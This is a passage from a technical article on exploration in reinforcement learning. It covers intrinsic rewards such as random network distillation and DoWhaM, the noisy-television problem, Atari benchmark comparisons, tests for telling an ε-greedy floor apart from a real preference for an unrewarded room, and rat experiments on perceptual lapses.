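| RND | error in copying a random network | explored widely and went to the objects |
| DoWhaM | an action that seldom has any effect, when it does have one | explored widely and went to the objects |

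The last reward is Seurin and colleagues' own. For each action, the agent keeps two totals: U, how often it has used the action, and E, how often the action changed anything. The bonus is

B = (η^(1 − E/U) − 1)/(η − 1),

where η sets how strongly the formula favours rarely effective actions. With η = 10, an action that works 2% of the time, such as picking something up, has a bonus of about 0.95. One that works 90% of the time, such as moving forward, has a bonus of about 0.03. The agent gets the bonus only when the action works, and the program divides it by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in that episode.

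A second test used a corridor with rooms on both sides, one of them locked. The DoWhaM agent, again without extrinsic reward, found the key, opened the locked room and picked up the ball inside in 7% of episodes. The other three agents did so in less than 0.6% of episodes and mostly stayed in the corridor.

In this test, the RND and DoWhaM agents both used each available action about equally often, as a randomly acting agent does. If we only counted actions, we would therefore infer a very high exploration floor. We can tell the agents apart only by looking at where they acted. The DoWhaM agent tried to pick things up when it stood in front of them, while the RND agent's attempts rarely changed anything.

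### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of using prediction error as a reward is that the agent keeps earning reward from random events it can't learn to predict. Suppose the model has to predict a coin flip, coded as 0 or 1. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, however many it has seen. With a discount factor of 0.9, flipping the coin forever gives the agent a total discounted reward of 2.5, even though it never learns anything. Researchers usually illustrate the problem with a television that shows random static.

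In the large-scale study, agents had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal worth 1 point. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Learning slowed drastically when the experimenters added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

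This can also happen in an environment without an added television. In the random-network study, Burda and colleagues also trained a prediction-error agent on Montezuma's Revenge, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a winning sequence. Near a doorway, the agent therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, so its prediction error there stayed high. The prediction-error agent's final score averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation.

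A curious agent can seek out randomness that an experimenter adds to the environment. The repeated actions had this effect because they came from the emulator and the model did not receive them as input. An ε floor inside the agent need not have the same effect, because the model can receive the action the agent finally takes and predict from that.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Reward the improvement in prediction instead of the error. The error on a coin flip never improves, so flipping earns nothing. Burda and colleagues note that such measures tend to be expensive to compute.
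- Use inverse dynamics features, so that the model ignores what the agent can't influence. This fails if the agent holds the remote control. In the maze with the television, agents with these features slowed down too.
- Use random network distillation. The output of g depends only on the screen, so the correct answer is never random and ĝ can in principle learn it.

The third fix is incomplete because a random process can also produce new screens endlessly. Seurin and colleagues built a maze whose first rooms had floors that changed colour every episode. The RND, COUNT and RIDE agents stayed in the coloured rooms, while the DoWhaM agent learned to go straight to the boxes and keys. DoWhaM has its own weakness, because a random change on the screen counts as an effect of the preceding action.

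### When the bonus drowns out the task

The agents described so far had little or no extrinsic reward to lose. Jordan and colleagues tested agents that did. Their grid has four connected rooms and two goals, one 10 steps from the start and worth 5 points, the other 17 steps away and worth 10. Each move has a 1/3 chance of producing the result of one of the other three actions instead. The agents learned with a form of Sarsa, with ε never below 0.02 and bonus weights β from 0 to 5.

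With β = 5, the agent practically ignored the extrinsic reward until the bonus had decayed. This is plausible because the bonuses are large relative to the goal rewards. The first time the agent takes an action, it receives a bonus of 5, equal to the reward at the nearer goal. After 100 times the bonus is down to 0.5, but a route of 17 such steps still adds up to 8.5 points before discounting, close to the value of the better goal. With a very low β, the agent kept going to the nearer goal and was unlikely to explore further.

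An observer could easily mistake the agent's early behaviour for the effect of a uniform floor. The agent hardly responds to the goals, and a uniform floor would also make behaviour insensitive to extrinsic reward. Unlike a uniform floor, though, the intrinsic reward steers the agent towards whatever it has done least. The two also differ over time. In all the settings, a larger β went with more varied behaviour, but this link weakened as the bonus decayed.

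### Do bonuses beat random actions?

Designers add intrinsic rewards because random actions fail in tasks like the twenty-step lock. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared a prediction-error bonus with three random methods, including ε-greedy and softmax choice, on 14 Atari games. The bonus gave the best learning curve in seven.

Random network distillation strengthened the case for bonuses. The table shows final average scores on six Atari games with very rare rewards. The baseline is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that explores only by sampling from its own action probabilities.

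| Game | PPO | PPO with random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The bonus made an enormous difference in three games and little or none in the others.

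A year later, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) examined how much of the progress came from the bonuses themselves. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, they gave every agent the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and changed only the bonus. The recent bonuses did not significantly improve performance on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On easier games they could reduce it, sometimes to below the level of ε-greedy.

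These results don't contradict each other, because the learning algorithm and the amount of training differed, but a high score can't be attributed entirely to a bonus. Later progress is also hard to attribute. Agent57, a 2020 system that used intrinsic rewards and outperformed the human benchmark on Atari, differed from earlier agents in much more than its bonus. Seurin and colleagues isolated the bonus better, but compared it mainly with other bonuses and in small grid worlds, where DoWhaM needed between a half and a tenth of the training data.

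Small samples add to the uncertainty. Jordan and colleagues ran eight standard algorithms on 14 simple tasks and concluded that a reliable comparison needs at least 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. Highly cited work often uses one to five. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting for Montezuma's Revenge with ten new runs, the results differed greatly from the average of their five earlier runs. They think this is probably because a whole run can depend on a single early choice, such as going left or right out of the first room.

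The evidence suggests that bonuses can help a great deal where random actions almost never reach a reward, but it doesn't show that they are better than ε-greedy in general.

### A lively display and a dull answer

Scores depend on how well an agent learns. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) instead calculate what an agent would do if it maximized its intrinsic reward perfectly.

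The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The machine also has a display that, when on, shows a digit that depends on the button the agent presses and a colour that depends on a fair coin. With its first action, the agent permanently chooses to inspect or play. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. In both modes, the agent notices the alarm if it rings.

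The agent knows from the start how the display works, so playing with it reveals nothing new. An agent that inspects instead could make up a realistic record of the display by flipping coins. But an agent that plays can't make up the answer it missed, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later. Viteri and colleagues show that if the agent inspects with probability s, its worst-case error in reproducing the answer is (1 − s)/2, so an agent that never inspects can do no better than guess.

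Several well-known rewards nevertheless make playing the best choice.

A count-based agent receives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for each observation, where N is how often it has seen that observation before. After an inspection, nearly every observation is zero, and the agent earns about 63 points in 1,000 steps. With the display on, observations vary more, and an agent that keeps pressing the same useful button earns about 104 points in the same time. The best policy skips inspection in any run of at least 64 steps.

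The **surprise** reward is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. The first observation is worth 2 bits on average in either mode. After that, the agent earns 1 bit for each coin flip on the display, which adds about 4.7 bits with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing earns more total reward for every discount factor below 1.

An **empowerment** reward measures how much the agent's choice of actions can influence a later observation. The display gives the agent 1 bit of influence whenever it is on, and the agent loses that influence if it switches the display off to learn something.

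By contrast, an agent rewarded for information gain, the change in its beliefs about how the world works, gains an average of 2 bits about the alarm over an unlimited future, whichever mode it chooses. Inspection provides 1 of those bits immediately, so any agent that discounts the future inspects. Without discounting, the two modes are equally rewarding.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how the reward measures a change in beliefs. In a second example, the agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or three of them one after another. If the reward is information gain, the agent prefers to learn all four. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the agent prefers to learn only three, because learning four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three in turn earns 1 each time, or 3 in total.

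These are exact results about ideal agents, and a trained agent might behave differently. The standard for good exploration is also strict, because it is based on the worst case. With the beliefs that Viteri and colleagues assign, an agent that plays and hears nothing for ten alarm signals in a row gives a later alarm a probability of only 1 in 1,025, which is certain enough for most purposes. Still, the example shows that an agent can be intrinsically motivated, pursue its reward perfectly and pass up information it could get with one button press. An observer who expects a curious agent to search for answers would fail to recognize this agent as curious.

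### Marks of an intrinsic reward

These agents seek out very different things, but some behaviours recur. One is persistence after the task is done. Burda and colleagues noticed that once agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the extrinsic rewards they could reliably get, they often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls" and tentatively suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and the agent has therefore experienced them less often than safe ones.

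A second sign is that the agent pursues a goal over many steps. In one episode of the same game, an agent passed through 17 rooms, collected keys and a sword, and opened two doors before it picked up a torch for the first time. Independent, randomly chosen actions would almost never produce such a route, but extrinsic rewards along the way may explain part of it. The agents' planning was also limited. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer ones, and the agents only rarely happened to do this.

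The third mark is that the agent gives up extrinsic reward. The agent with β = 5 did this, as did the agents that watched television instead of crossing the maze. Seurin and colleagues found a milder case when they scattered objects through rooms that the agent only had to cross. The more objects there were, the worse every method did at reaching the exit. The dance with the skulls is weaker evidence, because by then the agent had little left to gain from the game.

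Decay with familiarity is the least dependable mark, because it depends on the formula.

| Intrinsic reward | When it fades |
|---|---|
| Count bonus | with every repetition |
| Prediction error | as the model learns, but never for random events |
| Random network distillation | as the predictor learns similar screens |
| Information gain | once the agent's beliefs settle |
| Empowerment | not with familiarity, only if the agent loses influence |

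People stop being curious about a particular question once they have the answer. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) give the example of a reader who finishes a gripping novel and doesn't buy it again, but does return to the bookshop for another. They argue that existing forms of machine curiosity would not produce both behaviours.

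A decline in visits is weak evidence of curiosity on its own, because designers also lower ε during training. Adding a new room can help separate the two explanations. If a novelty reward caused the earlier visits, the unfamiliar contents should make the agent explore more again, whereas an ε that has fallen to 0.01 stays at 0.01 whatever the room contains.

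## An unrewarded room: testing a simulated agent for a floor or a preference

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor to an exit worth 1 point. Halfway along, a doorway leads to an empty room, and the time lost on each visit to the room lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points. The agent has four actions and follows an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. We have a record of 10,000 passes, where a pass is the agent's first arrival at the doorway in a run. We want to know whether the agent enters the room because of the floor or because it values being there.

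### Counting visits

If the room is one step off the path, random draws send the agent in on 0.1/4 = 2.5% of passes, so we expect 250 entries in 10,000 passes. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 16, so about 95% of such records will contain between 219 and 281 entries. A count of 400 would rule out a floor of 0.1 as the only cause, but a count of 260 would be weak evidence either way.

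Weak preferences are hard to detect this way. Suppose a novelty reward for the room builds up between visits and outweighs the 0.1 points on one pass in 180. The agent then enters the room on 3.0% of passes instead of 2.5%. We would need about 6,400 passes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test that wrongly rejects a pure floor 5% of the time.

This calculation requires knowing ε, since a floor of 0.12 would also produce a rate of 3.0%. If we don't know ε, we can compare entering the room with the other two non-greedy actions at the doorway, walking back and bumping into the opposite wall. Under a uniform floor, each of the three should account for a third of the deviations. Suppose the agent enters the room 300 times, walks back 250 times and bumps into the wall 250 times. Out of 800 deviations, we would expect 267 entries into the room, with a standard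 deviation of 13, so 300 is 2.5 standard deviations too many. Chance alone would produce an excess this large about 0.6% of the time, or about 2% if we chose the room only after seeing that it had the highest count.

Softmax choice can produce the same imbalance because it makes mistakes more often when they lose less reward. If walking back loses 0.2 points and entering the room loses 0.1, a softmax agent will enter the room more often than it walks back, even if it doesn't value the room. Ties in value are also a problem. If the room had a second door further along the corridor, the agent might lose no reward by walking through the room, and could do so on half its passes.

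Moving the room further away makes the test much stronger. If the agent needs three successive non-greedy moves to reach it, the expected number of entries in 10,000 passes is 10,000 × 0.025³ ≈ 0.16. Three or more entries would occur in only about one record in 1,750, and a few dozen would rule out independent random draws as the explanation.

The length of each stay is also informative. Suppose the greedy move in the room leads back out and the other three moves don't. The agent then stays for another step with probability 0.075, and the average stay is 1/0.925 ≈ 1.08 steps. If only random draws kept it there, it would stay for five steps or more about once in 32,000 entries.

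### Random moves that last

The predictions for distant rooms and long stays assume that the agent makes a new random draw at every step, which an εz-greedy agent doesn't do. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020), which proposed the rule, the agent has a probability ε of drawing an action and a number n, and it then takes that action n times in a row. The probability of n is proportional to 1/n², so about 61% of these runs last one step and 24% last three or more. Some models of foraging animals use similar distributions, in which the animal picks a random direction and keeps to it for a random time.

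An εz-greedy agent has only a floor, but its behavior can look like a preference. If the distant room lies three steps straight ahead through the doorway, the agent enters it about 60 times in 10,000 passes, compared with 0.16 times under ordinary ε-greedy. In the nearby room, about 13% of its stays last five steps or more, because it keeps pushing against the far wall.

We can fix the distance test by putting corners in the route. Repeating one action can't take the agent round a corner, so with a turn at every step, the expected number of entries returns to about 0.16. Dabney and colleagues found something similar in a task where only one sequence of actions earns the main reward. When they randomized what each action did in each state, εz-greedy performed no better than ordinary ε-greedy.

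An observer could well come across such an agent. On 57 Atari games, εz-greedy raised the median score of a strong agent, R2D2, from 16.4 to 17.8, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. Adding an intrinsic reward from random network distillation instead lowered R2D2's median score to 11.1.

Designers can also switch exploration on for a period. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploration that lasts for a single step, part of an episode, a whole episode or all of training. Suppose our agent acts at random from the doorway onwards in one run out of ten, and greedily in the rest. It still enters the nearby room about 250 times, and the other two deviations are just as common. But it reaches the distant room about 0.1 × 0.25³ × 10,000 ≈ 16 times, a hundred times as often as when the choice to explore is drawn separately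 at each step. Its average stay in the nearby room rises to four steps.

The timing of the deviations can reveal these periods. A random move at the doorway doesn't help predict the next move if the draws are independent. But if the agent explores in whole runs, any deviation shows that it is in one, so it will take a particular non-greedy action next with probability 25% instead of 2.5%.

Some of Pîslar and colleagues' agents start exploring when their predictions turn out wrong. The trigger compares an earlier value estimate with what happened over the next k steps:

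D = |V(then) − discounted reward since − γᵏ V(now)|

If the agent expected 1 point, has received nothing and now expects 0.4, D is about 0.6 when γ is close to 1. Exploration starts when D exceeds a threshold, which the program adjusts to keep the average exploration rate near a target. In two sets of episodes with the same 10% of exploratory steps, a fixed timer spaced the exploration periods evenly, while this trigger concentrated them in some parts of an episode and left none in others.

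If the agent's predictions often fail near the unrewarded room's doorway, it will enter that room more often than similar rooms elsewhere, even if it acts uniformly at random while exploring. Comparing different actions at the same doorway is therefore safer than comparing the same action at different doorways.

### Changing the price

Another test changes how much extrinsic reward the agent gives up by entering the room. We could raise that amount from 0.1 to 0.5 points and compare how often the agent enters. If only the floor sends it in, the rate stays at 2.5%. If a visit is worth a steady 0.3 points to the agent, it enters on 92.5% of passes when it gives up 0.1 points, because the room is then its greedy choice, and on 2.5% when it gives up 0.5. Trying amounts in between shows roughly what the visit is worth to it. Researchers have done comparable experiments with rats by changing their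 rewards.

If the agent's policy is frozen and it can't observe the new penalty, it will behave as before, whether its visits come from a floor or a preference. The designers therefore have to let it keep learning or include the penalty in what it observes. The test also needs a lot of data if the preference is weak. Detecting a fall from 3.0% to 2.5% takes about 13,000 passes at each penalty level, although we no longer need to know ε.

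Softmax choice makes a simple version of this test misleading, since a softmax agent also enters less often as the price rises. But we can still find out whether it values the room. For a softmax agent with temperature τ,

ln(P(enter)/P(walk on)) = (v − price)/τ,

where v is what the visit is worth to the agent apart from the price. Suppose the agent enters 11.5% as often as it walks on when the price is 0.1, and 0.31% as often when the price is 0.2. The logarithms are −2.17 and −5.78, and a straight line through them reaches zero at a price of 0.04. At that price, the agent would enter as often as it walks on, so the visit is worth 0.04 points to it. Without a preference, the line would reach zero at a price of 0.

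This method assumes that the agent uses softmax with a fixed temperature. An agent that adjusts its temperature to maintain a minimum entropy can keep entering the room at the same rate even when doing so loses it more reward, as in the four-door example.

Even a small penalty for visiting the room breaks ties, but errors in the agent's reward estimates are harder to deal with. An agent that wrongly estimates the room's extrinsic reward at 0.3 points responds to penalties in the same way as one with an intrinsic reward of 0.3. The designers can distinguish the two by letting the agent keep learning while it visits the room. An estimate of extrinsic reward should then fall towards the true value, while a steady intrinsic reward keeps the value of the visit high.

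### Removing the floor

In the floor-removal test, we set ε to zero, keep the learned policy frozen, and check whether the agent still enters the room. A floor at the doorway can't cause visits once ε is zero, so a single entry shows that something else is involved. If the agent still enters on one pass in 180, we need only about 540 passes for a 95% chance of seeing an entry, compared with 6,400 when counting visits with the floor on.

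Designers already do something close to this when they evaluate agents. Every million frames, Dabney and colleagues paused their Rainbow agents' learning and tested them for 500,000 frames, with ε at 0.001 or zero. With ε = 0.001 and four actions, random draws would still cause an average of 2.5 entries in 10,000 passes. Setting ε to zero can also leave other sources of randomness in place. The standard Rainbow agent doesn't use ε, because it explores through noise in its network's weights. A softmax agent needs its temperature lowered too.

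Freezing the policy matters because learning itself can make an agent explore. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action changes during training. In a typical run of a deep Q-network on Atari, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. The greedy action in an average state changes about a million times over the roughly 10 million updates in a full training run.

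These changes produced a surprising amount of exploration. With ε at zero after the first 2% of training, agents still learned well in many games. Performance collapsed in most games when the agents also had to act on an older copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames. If we set ε to zero but let our agent keep learning, it may therefore enter the room because an update has briefly raised the room's estimated value above the path's.

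Near-ties between action values seem to make this more likely. A learning method that widened the gaps between those values substantially reduced the changes. We can therefore repeat the test while making the agent give up more reward to enter the room, since small shifts in the estimates are less likely to overcome a larger gap.

A single frozen copy of an agent can misrepresent a preference that varies over time. Without memory or random choice, the copy does the same thing every time it reaches the doorway. If the agent's novelty reward favours the room on one pass in 180, the copy will enter either never or every time. We would have to save copies from many passes and run each one. This problem may not arise if the agent can remember when it last entered, because the frozen policy can then include the pattern.

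The floor may also have shaped the policy during training, before it was frozen. If the agent still visits the room after the floor is removed, the visits could be part of a learned detour, as in cliff walking, where an agent trained with random exploratory moves can learn a longer path away from the edge.

### Randomness copied from a teacher

An agent can also enter the room at random without having a floor of its own. Developers often train a student network to imitate the recorded actions of another agent, the teacher. If the teacher used ε-greedy exploration, the student learns the teacher's random actions as part of its own policy.

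*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a teacher that chooses uniformly at random with probability ρ and otherwise acts optimally. With unlimited data, a student that minimizes cross-entropy, the standard imitation loss, reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly. A student of our ε-greedy agent would therefore enter the room on 2.5% of passes, although the student's own program contains no ε. After a floor-removal test, we would wrongly conclude that the student values the room.

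Varying how much reward the agent gives up by entering the room should produce the opposite result. A frozen student has learned how often to take each action, not how much reward each action gives up, so it should enter just as often when entering gives up more reward. A deviation that continues without the floor but doesn't change with the reward given up is therefore a sign of copying. The student should also copy all three deviations equally often, which would be an odd coincidence if it valued the room.

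Lowering the sampling temperature removes copied errors. At a temperature of 0.5, the usual method squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which reduces the student's rate of entry from 2.5% to about 0.07%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the student outperforms a teacher of this kind when the temperature is low enough. They also trained a network only on chess games by human players rated up to 1,000, and at a temperature of 0.001 it reached a rating of around 1,500. They explain this as a kind of majority vote, in which different players' mistakes cancel out.

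But low temperatures suppress any rare action, whatever its cause. If the teacher entered the room on 10% of passes because it sometimes valued being there, a student at a very low temperature would never enter, so we couldn't infer the teacher's reasons from the student's behaviour.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, show that a student may be unable to recover a teacher's underlying policy at all. They write the noisy policy as

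π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην,

where π* is the clean policy, ν is the noise and η is the share of noisy choices. If η and ν are unknown, different clean policies can produce the same behaviour. For example, a teacher might choose the room on 10% of passes by its clean policy. Or its clean policy might never choose the room, while noise sends it there 10% of the time. The records would be identical.

To get around this, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean policy always picks one action and that the noise never gives any action a probability above ρ. If η(1 + ρ) is less than 1, the clean policy's action is still the most common. With uniform noise over four actions, this holds for η below 0.8.

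When the noise is known, developers can avoid copying it by adding the same noise to the student's policy before comparing it with the teacher's. Sriraman and colleagues tested a method based on this idea. The task was to add 31 numbers step by step and give the remainder after division by 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each step, and after one error the rest of its answer was random. The student learned nothing useful from ordinary imitation but reached perfect accuracy with the new method.

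How faithfully a student copies its teacher can depend on which of them generates the training experience. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) compares students of Q-learning teachers that acted with ε = 0.1. Students that generated their own experience matched the teacher better in states the teacher rarely visited, and reached the teacher's full performance in about a third as many steps as students that learned from the teacher's experience. The student's behaviour inside our room, which the teacher seldom entered, could therefore depend on whose experience it was trained on.

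Students can also copy a whole pattern of exploration. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, recorded a policy while lowering its ε from 1 to 0, and trained a transformer on the recordings. In one test, the transformer had to find an invisible goal on a 9 by 9 grid, with 20 steps per episode. It explored the grid to find goals it hadn't seen in training, and improved from episode to episode without any change to its weights.

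Such an agent can explore widely at first and then settle down, as a curious agent would, even though its program has no floor or novelty reward. Clearing its memory should make it explore again, even in a room it has visited many times.

### The last pass

Removing the exploration floor or making the agent give up reward doesn't separate a preference from instrumental exploration, because an agent seeking information will also explore without random draws and give up some reward to do so. The last-step test separates them because it measures what the agent does when it can no longer use what it learns.

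Suppose there is a 2% chance that the room contains a prize of 0.6 points that returns on every pass. An agent that looks and finds nothing loses 0.1 points, so looking lowers its expected score on the current pass by 0.1 − 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.088 points. If the prize is there, the agent gains a net 0.5 points on each later pass, so the information is worth an average of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 points per remaining pass. Looking is worthwhile only if at least nine passes remain after the current one. An agent that explores only for information should therefore stay out on the last nine passes, but one that values the room itself may still go in. With the floor on, random draws also continue at 2.5% to the end, so it is best to set ε to zero for this test.

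Trained agents can behave quite closely in line with this kind of reasoning. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) gave agents with memory a choice between an option whose reward was always 0 and a risky one whose average reward varied from game to game and was usually negative. Lange and Sprekeler calculated how many times an ideal agent should try the risky option given the length of the game, and the trained agents matched this well. When a game was too short for them to benefit from the information, the agents did not try the risky option.

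The agent needs information about how much time is left. Lange and Sprekeler gave their agents a clock, and the simulated agents in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) received the length of the task as an input. Without such information, an agent may explore on its last pass as if more passes would follow. Lange and Sprekeler warn that a strategy learned for one lifetime length may not work well for another. If we train an agent on runs of 100 passes and stop it after 50, its exploration on the fiftieth pass may be sensible for the task it learned.

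A more serious problem is that reward-seeking agents can explore even when training gives no weight to reward from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained transformer agents with only extrinsic reward on tasks that repeated for about 30 episodes on average. In a task with three options, the agents scored 0.70 and an ε-greedy agent scored 0.50, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

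The experimenters then set the weight on later episodes to zero during training, so the agents had no incentive to gather information for future use. In the three-option task, the agents kept exploring and did about as well as before. In a gridworld, their score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, which suggests some of their exploration there depended on later reward.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute the remaining exploration to something like Thompson sampling, in which the agent makes a random guess about the options, consistent with its experience so far, and acts on it. Their agents' choices varied a great deal at first and became more predictable with experience. If such an agent entered our room on the last pass, it would be neither gathering useful information nor following an intrinsic reward. We could check by giving it more experience of the room while keeping the reward lost per visit the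 same. Its visits should become rarer as evidence builds up, whereas visits driven by a steady preference would continue.

### Reading the draws and the values

With access to the code, we can record whether each action came from a random draw. If the agent entered the room 300 times and 250 entries came from random draws, the other 50 need another explanation. This is much more direct than inferring an excess from the total number of entries.

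The record has to cover everything that counts as exploration. An εz-greedy agent makes one draw and then repeats the action, so a log of draws would mark only the first step. The program should mark every step of the repeat or exploration period. A softmax agent samples every action, so it has no separate group of forced actions to mark. A student that copied its teacher's deviations also has no ε draws to record.

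We can then read the value the agent assigns to entering the room. Walking on is worth 1 point in our example, and entering is worth 0.9 in extrinsic reward. If the agent's estimate for entering is 0.9, it doesn't value the visit for its own sake. If the estimate is 1.2, we need to find out where the other 0.3 points come from.

Some agents estimate extrinsic and intrinsic reward separately, including those of Pîslar and colleagues that used random network distillation. If our agent did this, we might read 0.9 for the extrinsic part and 0.3 for the intrinsic part, which would be good evidence of a preference. If it estimates only the total, we can send it into the room many times and measure the average extrinsic reward that follows. If that average is 0.9 and training never included an intrinsic reward, the estimate of 1.2 is wrong.

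Even a direct reading can mislead if taken at the wrong moment. Some of Pîslar and colleagues' agents pursued only intrinsic reward during exploration periods and only extrinsic reward otherwise. Such an agent might enter our room because the room's intrinsic value is high, then stop when the designers switch exploration off. These visits still express a preference by the functional definition, because the agent uses its own valuation to choose where to go while exploring. However, that preference affects its behaviour only during the exploration periods, which the designers control.

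The table gives the results to expect if an agent's visits have a single cause, no randomness is copied and there are no ties. The agent must also know how much reward it loses by visiting the room and how many passes remain.

| Test | Uniform floor, separate draws | Instrumental exploration | Preference for the room | Error or habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare actions at the doorway | all deviations equally common | more visits where the agent is unsure | more visits to the valued room | depends on past training |
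| Room three moves away | about 0.16 entries in 10,000 passes | can be many | can be many | can be many |
| Length of stay | about 1.08 steps | until the agent has looked | as long as staying is worth the cost | depends on past training |
| Raise the price | no change | visits stop when information costs too much | visits stop when the price exceeds the room's worth | an overestimate responds to price; a habit may not |
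| Set ε to zero, policy frozen | visits stop | visits can continue | visits can continue | visits can continue |
| Last pass | same rate | no visits | visits can continue | visits can continue |
| Log the random draws | every visit comes from a draw | visits without draws | visits without draws | visits without draws |
| Read the values | path worth more than room | visit valued for later extrinsic reward | intrinsic reward raises the room's value | an overestimate exceeds what the room pays; a habit may not show |

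## Rats and monkeys: are errors on easy trials noise or exploration?

Experimenters can't set ε to zero in a rat or directly read the value it assigns to each choice, but they can change how much it loses by choosing wrongly, which is a form of the price test. One group did this to find out why rats make lapses, which are errors on trials easy enough that the animal should have answered correctly.

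Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to judge whether a one-second stream of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. The streams had between 9 and 16 events per second. The rat got 24 microlitres (μL) of water for going to the port on its right if the rate was above 12.5, or to the port on its left if it was below 12.5.

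A rat will often go wrong near 12.5, where fast and slow are hard to tell apart. Its errors should disappear as the rate moves away from that boundary. Instead they level off above zero. The usual formula for this is

P(right) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ(x),

where Φ(x) climbs from 0 to 1 as the rate x increases. The rat's error rate levels off at γ for slow streams and at λ for fast ones. In 17 rats and 347,537 trials, the total lapse rate γ + λ averaged 0.06 when the rats had both clicks and flashes, 0.17 with flashes alone and 0.21 with clicks alone. If a rat's lapses are equally common on both sides, a total of 0.21 means that it goes the wrong way on about one very easy trial in ten.

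The lapses are more than an artefact of curve fitting. A formula without them fitted worse in 15 of the 17 rats on one standard criterion and in all 17 on another. It also made the rats seem to combine sight and hearing more precisely than an ideal observer could with the same two signals. That anomaly disappeared when the formula included a separate lapse rate for each condition.

### Three models of a lapse

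In the inattention model, the rat misses the stimulus on some trials and guesses. The total lapse rate is then the share of trials on which it doesn't attend.

The fixed-error model assumes that the rat chooses at random on a constant fraction ε of trials, whatever it saw or heard. This is an ε-greedy rule, but it also describes a rat that sometimes turns the wrong way by accident. Pisupati and colleagues point out that a fixed ε and motor error look the same in behaviour, so even a perfect fit would not show that rats explore at a fixed minimum rate.

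Pisupati and colleagues' own proposal is uncertainty-guided exploration. Here the rat knows that the stream was fast but isn't sure what each port pays after a fast stream, so it sometimes tries the other one. They model this with softmax choice, which gives

λ = 1/(1 + exp(β × reward on the right))
γ = 1/(1 + exp(β × reward on the left)).

The parameter β is the inverse of the temperature, and it falls as the rat becomes less certain of the values. Blurry perception adds to this uncertainty. If a rat can't tell whether a stream was fast, it learns little about the reward for fast streams from getting a drop of water at the right port.

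The models predict different results when only one port's reward changes. Suppose a rat errs on 8.5% of very easy trials on each side, and the experimenters raise the reward at the right-hand port by 50%. For the inattention model, suppose also that when the rat guesses, it now picks the right-hand port 70% of the time instead of 50%.

| Model | Errors on fast trials | Errors on slow trials |
|---|---|---|
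| Before the change, all models | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Inattention | 5.1% | 11.9% |
| Fixed error | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Uncertainty-guided exploration | 2.8% | 8.5% |

If an agent had a minimum rate of random choice, and its random choices favoured the more rewarding port, its error rates would be the same as those produced by inattention. A change in errors on only one side would therefore be evidence against this kind of forced exploration, as well as the kind that chooses randomly between the ports with equal probability.

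### Changing the water

Pisupati and colleagues raised the reward at the right port to 36 μL in one group of rats and cut it to 16 μL in another. In a third experiment, they kept the right port's reward unchanged and rewarded rats half the time when they wrongly went left on fast trials. Each change altered how much water a rat lost by making an error on a fast trial, but the loss for an error on a slow trial stayed at 24 μL.

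| Change | Average loss from an error on a fast trial | Rats | Trials | Lapses on fast trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right port pays 36 μL | 36 μL | 3 | 6,976 | fell |
| Right port pays 16 μL | 16 μL | 3 | 11,164 | rose |
| Wrong choice pays half the time | 12 μL | 5 | 34,292 | rose |

Lapses on slow trials did not change, as the exploration model predicts. The third experiment is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that rats concentrate harder when more water is available. Rewarding some wrong choices increased the available water, but the rats made more errors.

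The result is good evidence against a fixed error rate in these animals, but three rats per group are too few to estimate how common the pattern is among rats.

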